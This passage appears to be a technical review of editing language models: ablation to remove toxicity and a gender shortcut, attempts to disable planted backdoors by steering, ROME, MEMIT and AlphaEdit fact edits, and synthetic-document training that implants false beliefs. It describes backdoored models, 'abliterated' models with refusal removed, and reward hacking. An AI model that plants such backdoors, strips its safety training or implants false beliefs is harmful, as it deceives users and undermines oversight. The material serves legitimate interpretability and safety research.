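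Li and colleagues expected the cuts to keep the model's way of computing largely intact, because a cut only takes information away from later components. But through self-repair, later components may respond to what is missing. Li and colleagues also warn that a replacement value of zero can be so unusual for a component that it acts as a strong signal. This may be why 12 cuts with zeros had a similar effect to 84 cuts with averages, since some of the 12 may work by disturbing later components. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose another way to ablate components and report that it measures their importance better than earlier methods. This doesn't show whether it would also make better edits.

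GPT-2 Small is a very old model, and cutting paths in it only partly reduced toxicity, so the result is modest evidence for the method. The evidence for ablation is stronger where researchers understood what they were switching off.

### Ablating features that a person has read

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier that used only gender would get all of these examples right, so no amount of fitting to them could correct it.

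They then tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time. When the same answers were scored as guesses about gender, 87.4% were correct, so the classifier had mostly learned to detect gender.

To repair the classifier, Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, whose directions they call features, and estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers. They took the slope at ten points between the feature's actual activation and zero, which takes more compute than the single slope used in attribution patching but is more accurate.

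This gave them 67 features. They read the texts that activated each one, looked at the words whose probabilities it affected, and judged whether it was related to profession. They judged that 55 were not, many of them features for language about women, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the original biased biographies.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
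|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained on biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After ablation and retraining, the classifier reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for one trained on balanced data, though it did slightly worse on its weakest group. Retraining with the 55 features switched off improved its accuracy on professions and further reduced its accuracy on gender, even though the biased biographies rewarded using gender as much as they had the first time.

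The edit carried over to male nurses and female professors because a person supplied information that the training examples lacked. Sixty-seven yes-or-no decisions, like the 12 cuts, are very few choices, but that can't fully explain the result. Marks and colleagues also ablated 55 neurons chosen by their measured effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, which the person reading features didn't have. Accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%. When they used the balanced set to choose 55 features instead, accuracy matched the human reader's 88.5%, but the score on the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

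They had also planned to interpret the neurons by hand, but gave up because almost none made sense. More recent work by Tigges and colleagues on neurons in a larger model suggests that this might now go better.

The result has limits beyond the size of the model. The new inputs were still biographies from the same dataset and the same two professions. The edit cut off the classifier's access to gender without removing anything from Pythia-70M itself. The autoencoder also fails to account for 1 to 15% of the variance in activations, and some information about gender could pass through in that part. The most important limit is that gender is easy to recognise in a list of features. It would be harder to decide which features to ablate to remove a tendency to mislead users.

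Researchers can also ablate a direction during fine-tuning, so that the model can't come to depend on it. Casademunt and colleagues proposed one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025.

### Sixteen models with hidden triggers

A backdoor is harder to remove because the unwanted behaviour rarely appears. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

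They tried this because another local edit is popular. On Hugging Face, a site where people share models, more than 9,000 models have "abliterated" in their names. The people who made these models removed the direction associated with refusing requests, so the models comply with almost anything. People have downloaded some of them millions of times. Whoever makes such a model could also add a backdoor, and a user could not easily notice it.

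Abliteration's popularity is weaker evidence than careful testing, but it suggests that a local edit can change a behaviour on a very wide range of inputs when that behaviour depends on one direction. A user who wants to remove a backdoor would need to know whether it also depends on one direction.

Harabor and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream as the model writes. If h is the stream, u a direction and c the strength of the push, steering replaces h with

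h + c·u.

On ordinary inputs where h has no component along u, ablation changes nothing, but steering still shifts h by the full c. Steering is therefore more likely to damage the model's other behaviour, and if it fails, that doesn't prove ablation would have failed too.

They built their first probe direction from the six questions in an earlier Anthropic post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which had used probes to detect models with planted triggers like those in the *Sleeper Agents* study. Steering the models along this direction worked no better than steering them in random directions. Apparently, a direction that shows whether a backdoor is active doesn't necessarily control it. Hase and colleagues similarly found that tracing a fact was a poor guide to editing it.

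No single push switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A push tuned to each model separately might still work, but a user would have to know about the backdoor to tune the push.

A direction built from the trigger did better. This fits the other results, because comparing activations with and without the trigger directly shows what it changes. In practice, though, the user wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers. Anyone who had tested only with such benchmarks could have reported that steering worked and did no harm.

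Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's trigger from the behaviour it causes, assuming that the auditor already knows this behaviour. They studied triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings of characters. They learned steering vectors that produce the behaviour without the trigger, then compared the vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what they represent. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

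### Why planted behaviours may flatter local edits

To test whether an edit or a detection method works, researchers need a behaviour they know is present, so they often plant one, usually by fine-tuning a trained model on examples of a single peculiarity. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Realism is a general problem for this kind of research, because a planted behaviour may not be implemented in the network in the same way as a naturally learned one.

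In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They chose three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They planted each quirk in seven ways, mainly in OLMo2-1B, a small model whose training data is all public. They also made versions with Google's Gemma 3, for a total of 61 models.

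A behaviour that appears more often is easier to spot, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each OLMo model showed it about equally often when the relevant subject came up. Except for some of the cake models, the versions had rates within six percentage points of the reference version's. On unrelated subjects, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

Six of the seven methods were ordinary fine-tuning of a finished model. For the seventh, Szablewski and colleagues repeated a stage of OLMo's original training with altered data, so the model learned the peculiarity along with everything else in that stage. They then tried to identify the behaviours with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

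The tools' success varied widely among models that behaved alike. The version whose original training was altered was usually among the hardest to interpret. Many of the 96 distilled models were even harder. Each of these was a fresh model of the other design, trained on a planted model's answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones.

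The researchers' tentative explanation is that the usual fine-tuning examples have an unnatural style. Training on them would leave traces of that style in the model as well as the behaviour, and the tools may detect those traces. A distilled model is trained on another model's ordinary answers instead of these examples.

An obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, which Minder and colleagues found made planted behaviours harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues did not find this consistently. In their eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

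None of these experiments tried to remove a behaviour, so applying their results to local edits is an extrapolation. If ordinary fine-tuning leaves a strong, distinct trace, a researcher can find it easily and may be able to ablate it without affecting much else. A behaviour that a model learned throughout training may be mixed in with other abilities, so an edit that removes a behaviour planted by fine-tuning could fail here or do more harm.

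This step is plausible but not certain, because a behaviour that is hard to interpret isn't always hard to cut. The search in *Circuit Breaking* needed examples of toxic text but did not require interpreting the network. The models in the *Lottery* were also small, with about a billion parameters, and their quirks were much simpler than deception.

The objection doesn't apply equally to all the evidence on ablation. GPT-2 learned its toxicity from its original training data, so Li and colleagues' modest result doesn't depend on a planted behaviour. The reliance on gender in Marks and colleagues' classifier was partly planted, since the model had learned about gender from ordinary text but the researchers arranged the data so that the classifier would use it. The backdoors in *Ghost Hunt* were fully planted. If planted behaviours are easier to edit, steering's failure to switch them off is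 stronger evidence against steering than a failure on natural behaviours would have been.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that researchers check a model organism's general abilities and the naturalness of its writing and activations, as well as the planted behaviour. It lists several earlier studies, including the *Lottery*, as reporting only how often the behaviour appeared, although Szablewski and colleagues did check a subset of answers for basic coherence and excluded one distilled model that failed. If planting has already made a model worse at conversation, comparing that model before and after an ablation may understate the harm the same ablation would do to an undamaged model.

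## How far does a weight edit of a single fact carry?

The cuts to GPT-2 and the ablation of gender features removed part of a computation, but correcting a fact also requires adding a new answer. The best-known method for this is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Its edits usually carry over to rewordings of the question that name the same subject. They carry over less well when the model has to write out the answer itself, and poorly to negated sentences and the logical consequences of the new fact.

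### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second weight matrix of an MLP as a store of keys and values. This matrix, W, turns the activations of the layer's neurons, a vector k, into the layer's output, Wk. On their reading, k is a key that identifies a subject, and Wk is a value that holds what the model recalls about it. Suppose a researcher wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME takes three steps:

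1. **Find the key k\*.** The researcher runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end with the tower's name, records k at the last token of the name, and takes the average. The averaging makes the key depend less on whatever precedes the name.
2. **Find the value v\*.** With the weights frozen, gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the tower remains a tower.
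3. **Write the pair into the matrix.** The new matrix W′ has to turn k\* into v\* while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia. As in the simpler formula for the Eiffel Tower, any other key q receives only part of the full change, v\* − Wk\*. With C included, that part is

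(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0), so the fraction is just the first coordinate of q. A paraphrase with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change, and a question with the key (0, 1) receives none. Whether 60% is enough depends on the margin. If the full change would move the margin from +3 in favour of "Seattle" to −3, then 60% of it moves the margin to −0.6 and the answer just about flips. At 40% it would stay at +0.6. (This assumes that the later layers respond in proportion.)

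The edit is both local and limited in reach because the formula does not change the output for any key perpendicular to k\*. Such a key may belong to a fact about another tower or to a question that should get the new answer.

C partly protects directions that ordinary keys use heavily. Suppose k\* = (1, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, because ordinary keys are usually larger in the second direction. The output for the key (0, 1) then changes by 20% as much as the output for k\*, compared with 50% if C were the identity.

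In a real model, the key depends mostly on the subject's name. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the words after the name can't affect the activations at its last token. A reworded question that names the Space Needle should therefore show most of the change, while a prompt that doesn't name it may show almost none. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same fact stated the other way round, so changing both takes two edits.

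### The usual scores

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for insertion into a model. Researchers usually report three scores on it:

- **Efficacy**, or success, is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the prompt used for the edit.
- **The paraphrase score** makes the same comparison on rewordings of that prompt.
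- **The neighbourhood score**, or specificity, covers similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other landmarks in Seattle. It is the share of prompts on which the old answer is still more probable than the new one.

In GPT-J, single ROME edits scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbours, compared with 83.0% on neighbours for the unedited model. The new fact also appeared in free text. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. It described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy both before and after the edit.

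The edit therefore changes more than the reply to one prompt, but the scores are lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. If an edited model gives the new answer, "Paris", a probability of 0.02 and the old answer, "Seattle", 0.01, the edit counts as a success, although the model will almost certainly say something else. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one by an average of 98 percentage points on the edit prompt. On paraphrases the difference was 63 points, even though the paraphrase score was 96.4%.

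A model that outputs noise will rank either answer above the other about half the time, so values near 50% on all three scores suggest a broken model rather than a half-successful edit.

### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of all the new facts, and let the columns of R be the changes that those keys need. MEMIT adds

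Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to the matrix, where C₀ is a scaled version of ROME's C. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. With a single new fact, k\* = (1, 0), and C₀ equal to the identity, the new fact gets only 1/(1 + 1), or half, of the change it needs. A larger C₀ protects the old facts more and gives the new one less.

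MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The change to the first layer is meant to supply a sixth of the required change, the second a fifth of what is still missing, and so on up to the last, which is meant to supply the remainder. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, GPT-J scored 98.9% on the edited prompts, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not change. Applying the same 10,000 edits one after another with ROME gave scores of about 50% on all three.

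*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions in which those keys have practically no component, called the null space. It then adds a projection that confines every update to these directions, so the matrix gives the same output as before for all the collected keys.

Protecting one key can change the edit's effect on others, as the two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the key (0.6, 0.8) belongs to a fact worth preserving. The only direction perpendicular to it is (0.8, −0.6). If an update along that direction gives k\* = (1, 0) its full change, it gives any key (a, b) the fraction a − 0.75b of that change. The preserved key gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, but the key (0, 1), which ROME's update did not affect, now gets −75%. If (0.6, 0.8) had instead belonged to a paraphrase of the edited fact, protecting it would have prevented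 the edit from applying to that paraphrase. A real matrix has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for updates that avoid these effects, but the guarantee still covers only the collected keys.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for efficacy and 94.2% on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score, which covers facts close to the edited ones, was 67.9%. This was the best of the methods they tested, but the unedited model had scored 89.5%, so the projection doesn't fully protect those facts.

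### When the model writes its own answer

An edited model can give the new answer far less often than an efficacy of 99% suggests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested this with QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited the right answer into a fresh copy of the model, and asked again. With Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate over six editing methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

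The average combines widely different results. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added module instead of changing the original weights, reached only 1.2%.

Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies each token of the right answer before the model predicts the next one. One QAEdit question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. A model that would have started with the wrong name is given "Horacio" anyway, and if it then predicts "Coppola", its answer is scored as partly correct. Earlier tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hid anything the model would have written after that point.

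Yang and colleagues made the test more realistic one feature at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of the questions. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies' test | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Put task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Have another model judge the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% |
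| Let the model decide where to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The largest drop comes at the end, when the answer is no longer cut off. Some edited models repeated the right name over and over. Others gave the right answer and then added words that made it wrong, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". These are failures for a user, but they don't show that the new fact is missing. ROME's 78.3% is probably a fairer measure of how far an edit carries than its 55.6%. The size of the last drop is also uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives 69.1% for ROME on the same model and benchmark. With a random sample of 3,000 questions, chance doesn't explain that difference.

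The extra text is less surprising because ROME chooses v\* to make the target words likely, without scoring what the model writes afterwards.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, object that the usual tests include no prompts about the edited subject for which the new answer would be wrong. For example, one CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. An edit that merely links her name to the word "English" would pass the efficacy and paraphrase tests. So they gave the edited models the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where almost any continuation except "English" would be acceptable. They also tried the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the plain prompt.

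Nine methods related to ROME, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, were tested with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the nine for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave exactly the answer named in the edit.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
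|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% | 75.6–86.4% |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% | 81.9–91.9% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% | 67.3–81.8% |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% | 34.2–55.8% |

A model that had learned the meaning of the edit would score low in the last two columns. Liu and colleagues conclude that these methods exploit shortcuts, much like an adversarial attack that changes a classifier's output with a meaningless tweak to the input.

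This result is to be expected because the word "not" comes after the actress's name. The key at the last token of her name is therefore the same in both prompts, and the edited matrix adds the same vector to the stream. Only later computation could distinguish the two prompts, and the search for v\* did not favour a vector that would lead to different answers, because every prompt in that search called for "English".

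I would still be careful with the claim that every method collapses on every dataset. On WikiCounterfact, the models rarely gave the edited answer after "is not", though edits made from negated sentences did carry over to prompts without negation. The main results don't test how an unedited model handles negation. Language models may often complete "is not" with the same answer they give after "is", and if Llama does this with facts from its original training, the failure isn't specific to editing. Each model had also received 2,000 edits, so accumulated damage may explain some of the failure.

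In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether the inserted statement was true or false. On CounterFact, MEMIT's success rate was 93.4% when the model had to produce the new answer, but only 37.3% when it had to judge the statement. On ZsRE, the rates were 96.5% and 48.8%. As they describe the test, the correct verdict was always "true", so random guessing would score 50%.

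The CounterFact result is more informative because its statements are false in reality, so a model that calls them false may well be relying on the old fact. The model could also be biased towards answering "false", which a set of statements contradicting the edit would have revealed. If it is relying on the old fact, these edits suppress that fact when the model completes a sentence but not when it judges whether a statement is true.

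### What else should change?

Some questions don't mention the new answer at all but depend on it. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France. Cohen and colleagues named such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and built a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. It has six kinds of test. Suppose an edit makes Ben the brother of Anna:

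- **Logical generalization:** Anna must now be Ben's sister.
- **Compositionality I:** the employer of Anna's brother is now Ben's employer.
- **Compositionality II:** if Carl is married to Anna, his wife's brother is now Ben.
- **Subject aliasing:** the new fact holds when the question uses Anna's nickname.
- **Preservation:** any other brother Anna had is still her brother.
- **Relation specificity:** Anna's birthplace stays the same.

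Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often failed to make the related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models did worst on the two compositional tests, and other work found that performance falls as the number of reasoning steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead calls logical generalization the hardest category.

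The key-value picture suggests why the question about Carl would be hard. The question doesn't name Anna, so the model has to work out that she is Carl's wife before it can look up her brother. If it does this in layers after the edited one, the edited matrix never receives Anna's key. A fact stated in the prompt avoids this problem because every layer can access it.

A missed consequence counts against an edit only if it follows from the new fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) discusses this problem. Researchers usually treat editing as belief revision, a topic in philosophy about how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new. The paper lists twelve open problems with this approach, in three groups: defining the task, building benchmarks for it, and assuming that language models have editable beliefs. One problem is that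 people want to be able to make any edit, but some edits have many unknown consequences.

An edit that puts the Space Needle in Paris doesn't specify which related facts should change. Someone may have moved the tower there, or it may never have stood in Seattle. In the second case, the 1962 World's Fair, for which Seattle built it, may have taken place in Paris too. CounterFact consists entirely of such invented changes. When an edit records a real event, such as an election, a researcher can at least look up what else changed.

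It is even harder to decide what should follow from an edit when the edited statement is vague. Hase and colleagues give an example from earlier editing work, the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. It is hard to say what would make that claim true, let alone what else should change if it were edited.

So a low score on ripple effects can result from the benchmark's assumptions as well as from a shallow edit. Testing negation depends less on such assumptions, because however someone revises their beliefs, they shouldn't say both that Darrieux's mother tongue is English and that it is not.

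### Damage from successive edits

Developers who correct facts as they become outdated will edit the same model repeatedly. Each edit slightly changes the output for every key that isn't perpendicular to the edited one. Suppose each edit shifts the output for an unrelated fact in a random direction, by 1% as much as an edit aimed at that fact would. The sum of random shifts grows with the square root of their number, so after 10,000 edits the total shift would be about √10,000 × 1% = 100%, as much as a direct edit. If the shifts all pointed the same way, 100 edits would have the same effect.

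*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that as edits to GPT-J accumulated, neighbourhood scores fell steadily under both ROME and MEMIT, and the model lost facts that earlier edits had inserted. It lost about a third as many of these facts under MEMIT as under ROME.

Yang and colleagues found much worse results when models had to write their own answers. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT each succeeded on at most 0.2% of the edited questions in any of the three models tested. The edited models also got almost every unrelated question wrong, so the edits had damaged them generally. MEMIT did best when it applied all 1,000 edits in one batch, but its success rate was still below 30%.

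AlphaEdit was supposed to prevent this, and the original paper reported that general abilities held up through 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) repeated the work with the original code. It confirmed the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, efficacy had fallen to 48 or 49% in all four models, and the other two scores were also close to 50%.

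Llama 3 8B also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end. Its score on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. A developer who only wanted to update facts could therefore weaken a model's safety training without noticing.

Some of the replication's results are hard to interpret. GPT-J's efficacy had recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 edits, which is unexpected if damage from the edits accumulates. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or comes from the test. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, when the probability-based scores looked excellent. The incoherence remained after they fixed one fault in the text-generation code, and they couldn't establish whether another fault or the editing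 caused it.

AlphaEdit's success also depended on the model. Efficacy was 99.8% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 48.9% in Phi-3 and 45.3% in Gemma 2 2B. The paper's tentative explanation for Gemma is that the model rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for this rescaling.

Developers of newer methods argue that the damage is avoidable, and they have proposed several remedies in 2026:

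- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link a model's general abilities to a few dominant directions in each weight matrix, which repeated edits disrupt. Their method, REVIVE, protects those directions, and they report large benefits in runs of up to 20,000 edits.
- Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, find that the methods which survive long runs all rescale each update using running statistics from earlier ones. Without this step, performance collapsed immediately. They prove that, under certain conditions, the step makes successive updates nearly perpendicular and limits their size, and they observed that early edits can even help later ones succeed.
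- *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In its examples from Llama-3-8B, both early and recent edits survived a run of 20,000, whereas AlphaEdit and other methods often lost edits or produced broken text.
- *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes an algorithm that, after every edit, yields exactly the model that a single batch of all the edits so far would have produced.

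The last of these is attractive because its design avoids the effect of making edits in sequence, leaving only whatever damage a single large batch does. The evidence for the others comes from their developers' own experiments. AlphaEdit also looked stable in its developers' experiments, which stopped at 3,000 edits, so I would want an independent replication before relying on a figure of 20,000.

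These remedies also do more to preserve edits than to extend them to related facts. A model can retain 20,000 edits and still fail to infer what follows from any of them. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to solve both problems by replaying earlier edits so the model retains them and training on preferences so it doesn't overfit to the target wording. It tests the result on text the model writes unaided.

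How closely edits are related may matter more than how many there are. ROME's key depends mainly on the subject's name, so two edits about the same person use nearly the same key, and the second can overwrite the first. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for such edits, RoSE, and tests how well the edited models follow instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RoSE's overall score was 67.3% after 20 successive edits and 59.2% after 40.

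## Does training implant a fact more deeply than a weight edit?

AlphaEdit and similar methods write short statements into a few weight matrices, and the edited models often fail to use the new fact in their reasoning. Another approach is to train a model on thousands of varied documents that treat the fact as true. In the most direct comparison so far, models trained this way used the fact in related tasks and kept asserting it when challenged, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did neither. Training worked less well for facts that contradict basic science. The comparison is uneven, however, because the trained models had far more data and more freedom to change.

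### Writing a world around a fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B Instruct accept 24 false facts, one at a time. For each fact, they started from several paragraphs describing the background and consequences of a world in which it is true. This description helps settle what follows from the fact, which an isolated edit leaves open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

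Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) turns the description into training text. A language model first lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then proposes ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a short tag in front of each synthetic document and did not train the model to produce it. Without the tag and the web pages, the fine-tuned model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

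Documents worked better when they stated the fact directly and agreed with the description. It made little difference whether they looked realistic or cited credible institutions. A notice at the top labelling the document false weakened the effect only for the least plausible facts.

For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each claim as a subject with an old and a new object.

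### Using the fact and defending it

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model would use it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer better fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and SDF did well on such tasks, except with the least plausible facts, while AlphaEdit did badly. Some of SDF's success may be recall rather than reasoning, since the training documents can state the consequences being tested.

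A model can also pass these tests without having the fact in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a tagged part of the prompt. When they put a new false fact in the tagged part and asked about its consequences, the model relied on it nearly as often as models trained on documents about that fact, unless the fact concerned events after the model's training data ended. These tests therefore measure whether a model uses a fact, but provide little evidence about where the fact is held.

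The methods differed more clearly when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that contained the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. SDF models usually kept to the implanted fact. Prompted models often dropped it, and models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly throughout.

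For example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment in August 2022 that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed. When warned about false training, the SDF model still said it had passed, by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model gave the true result. The AlphaEdit edit had either only suppressed the old fact or never properly implanted the false one.

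SDF doesn't seem to erase the old fact either. In a test with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted facts. In one case the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. The model evidently retained the true figure and ranked the false one above it. Slocum and colleagues did not set out to test whether the old fact could be extracted, so their results show how firmly a new fact is implanted but don't establish whether the old one is gone.

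SDF models also gave up the false fact much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This weakness may not be specific to SDF, because a detailed false account swayed the original model to a similar degree.

### Does the model represent the fact as true?

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. The probe therefore couldn't distinguish SDF from prompting, even though prompted models stopped asserting the false statements when challenged.

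They then ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and searched for a single direction that separated true from false across all of them. They trained each probe on 59 facts and tested it on the remaining one. They included implanted true facts to keep the probe from simply detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

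| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The strict probe missed every such fact |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly survived challenge; the strict probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenge; the strict probe detected it |
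| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny; the strict probe detected it |

A probe that detects a fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one such probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and that their documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief in another way, by translating a model's middle-layer activations into words and counting terms such as "false" and "mistaken". SDF models produced few of these terms when processing the false fact they had been trained on, but did produce them for other false facts. This suggests that training changes more than the final answer, at least in an 8-billion-parameter model.

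Training can implant a blatant falsehood unevenly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model gave to the false answers predicted success fairly well, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests. Using more different documents also helped with implausible facts. For one such fact, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same number of training steps, reduced the rate of answers that fitted the false fact from 80% to 50%.

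An implanted belief that passes the tests may still not have the effect a developer wants. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the tests to beliefs about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. It found that SDF did not protect the model against the broader misalignment that can follow from training on reward hacking.

### Why fine-tuning used to lose to local edits

Researchers long treated fine-tuning as a weak method for editing facts, which is odd if training on documents works so well. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) was an early sign that the method was better than its reputation. With two small changes to the usual procedure, one of which was to train only on the words of the new answer, fine-tuning matched or beat specialised methods when editing many facts together.

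Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame the way earlier studies ran the training. Editing research usually assumes that corrections arrive one at a time, so these studies trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next and never went back. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over the whole dataset several times and updates the weights on small batches of examples.

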